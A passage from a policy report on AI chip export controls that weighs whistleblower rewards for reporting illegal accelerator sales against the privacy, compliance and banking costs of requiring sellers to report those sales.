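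Some rewards for tips already exist. Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) explains that FinCEN's programme covers breaches of the anti-money-laundering laws and certain sanctions, while tips to BIS follow a separate process. A Justice Department pilot also accepts reports about export controls, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. A dedicated programme would mainly make the reward easier to understand, which probably matters a lot to someone deciding whether to risk a career.

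Rewards could make exposure much more likely. The earlier table on concealment uses a guess that each person who knows about a purchase has a 1% chance of exposing it. If rewards raised this to 5%, which is also a guess, the chance of exposure would rise from 2% to 10% for a $2 million purchase with two insiders, and from 18% to 64% for a $30 million purchase with twenty.

Whistleblower awards would have to come from fines, so the programme would work best on solvent firms, such as a server maker whose staff help to divert its products. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement. A front company with an empty account could not fund an award. The programme would not help with an unregistered cluster in Ohio, because the bill rewards only reports of export violations. The $30 million cluster could finish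 three runs of 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, so BIS would have to treat some tips as urgent.

### Privacy, small firms and bank accounts

A file of every accelerator sale would reveal what startups, universities and trading firms are building, and nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. Sellers already have this information, which lessens the privacy concern somewhat, but the government could search all the sellers' records together and later use them for other purposes, such as tax or immigration enforcement. Legal limits on how the records are used and a log of every search would help.

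A rule that covers every sale has one advantage for privacy. A report implies no suspicion, so the customer can be told about it. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, but businesses that file Form 8300 normally have to send the customer a written statement by the following 31 January. A buyer who receives such a statement can correct a mistake before an inspector arrives.

The total cost to sellers looks small. If each report took an hour at $75, 48,600 reports would cost about $3.6 million a year, compared with $140 billion of sales. But a reseller that handles three accelerator orders a year would have to learn the rules for those three, and mistakes can be expensive, as with the Arizona car dealer whose missing forms led to penalties of $118,140. The government could reduce the burden by asking only for what is on the invoice and finding the beneficial owner itself, or by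 letting the server maker file for its resellers.

Industry executives say that mandatory chip tracking would discourage exports and drive customers to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. A sales report is much less intrusive than a tracking device, though a foreign buyer may still dislike an American office knowing its address.

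Lawful firms could also lose their bank accounts. Banks sometimes drop whole categories of customers when checking them costs more than their business is worth, and a duty to flag accelerator purchases could lead banks to drop small AI clouds and Southeast Asian resellers. Placing the duty on sellers avoids most of this, because the bank has nothing new to check and never sees the report. Sellers might refuse unfamiliar customers, however. Those customers could try other sellers, but some would end up buying from careless ones.

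Even for the existing system, it is hard to show whether the benefits justify these costs. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) concluded that the government needs better information on how effective its anti-money-laundering efforts are. For chips, the case for reporting is strongest at $50 million and above, where about 240 orders a year would require reports and the buyers are mostly companies that already employ lawyers. A $500,000 threshold would cover a hundred times as many orders, many from university departments and small firms, and clusters of that size are by most accounts not yet very dangerous. A government could reasonably start at the higher threshold and lower it as the computing needed for a given capability falls, but chips sold in smaller orders in the meantime would not be recorded, and a small buyer would later look for those chips.
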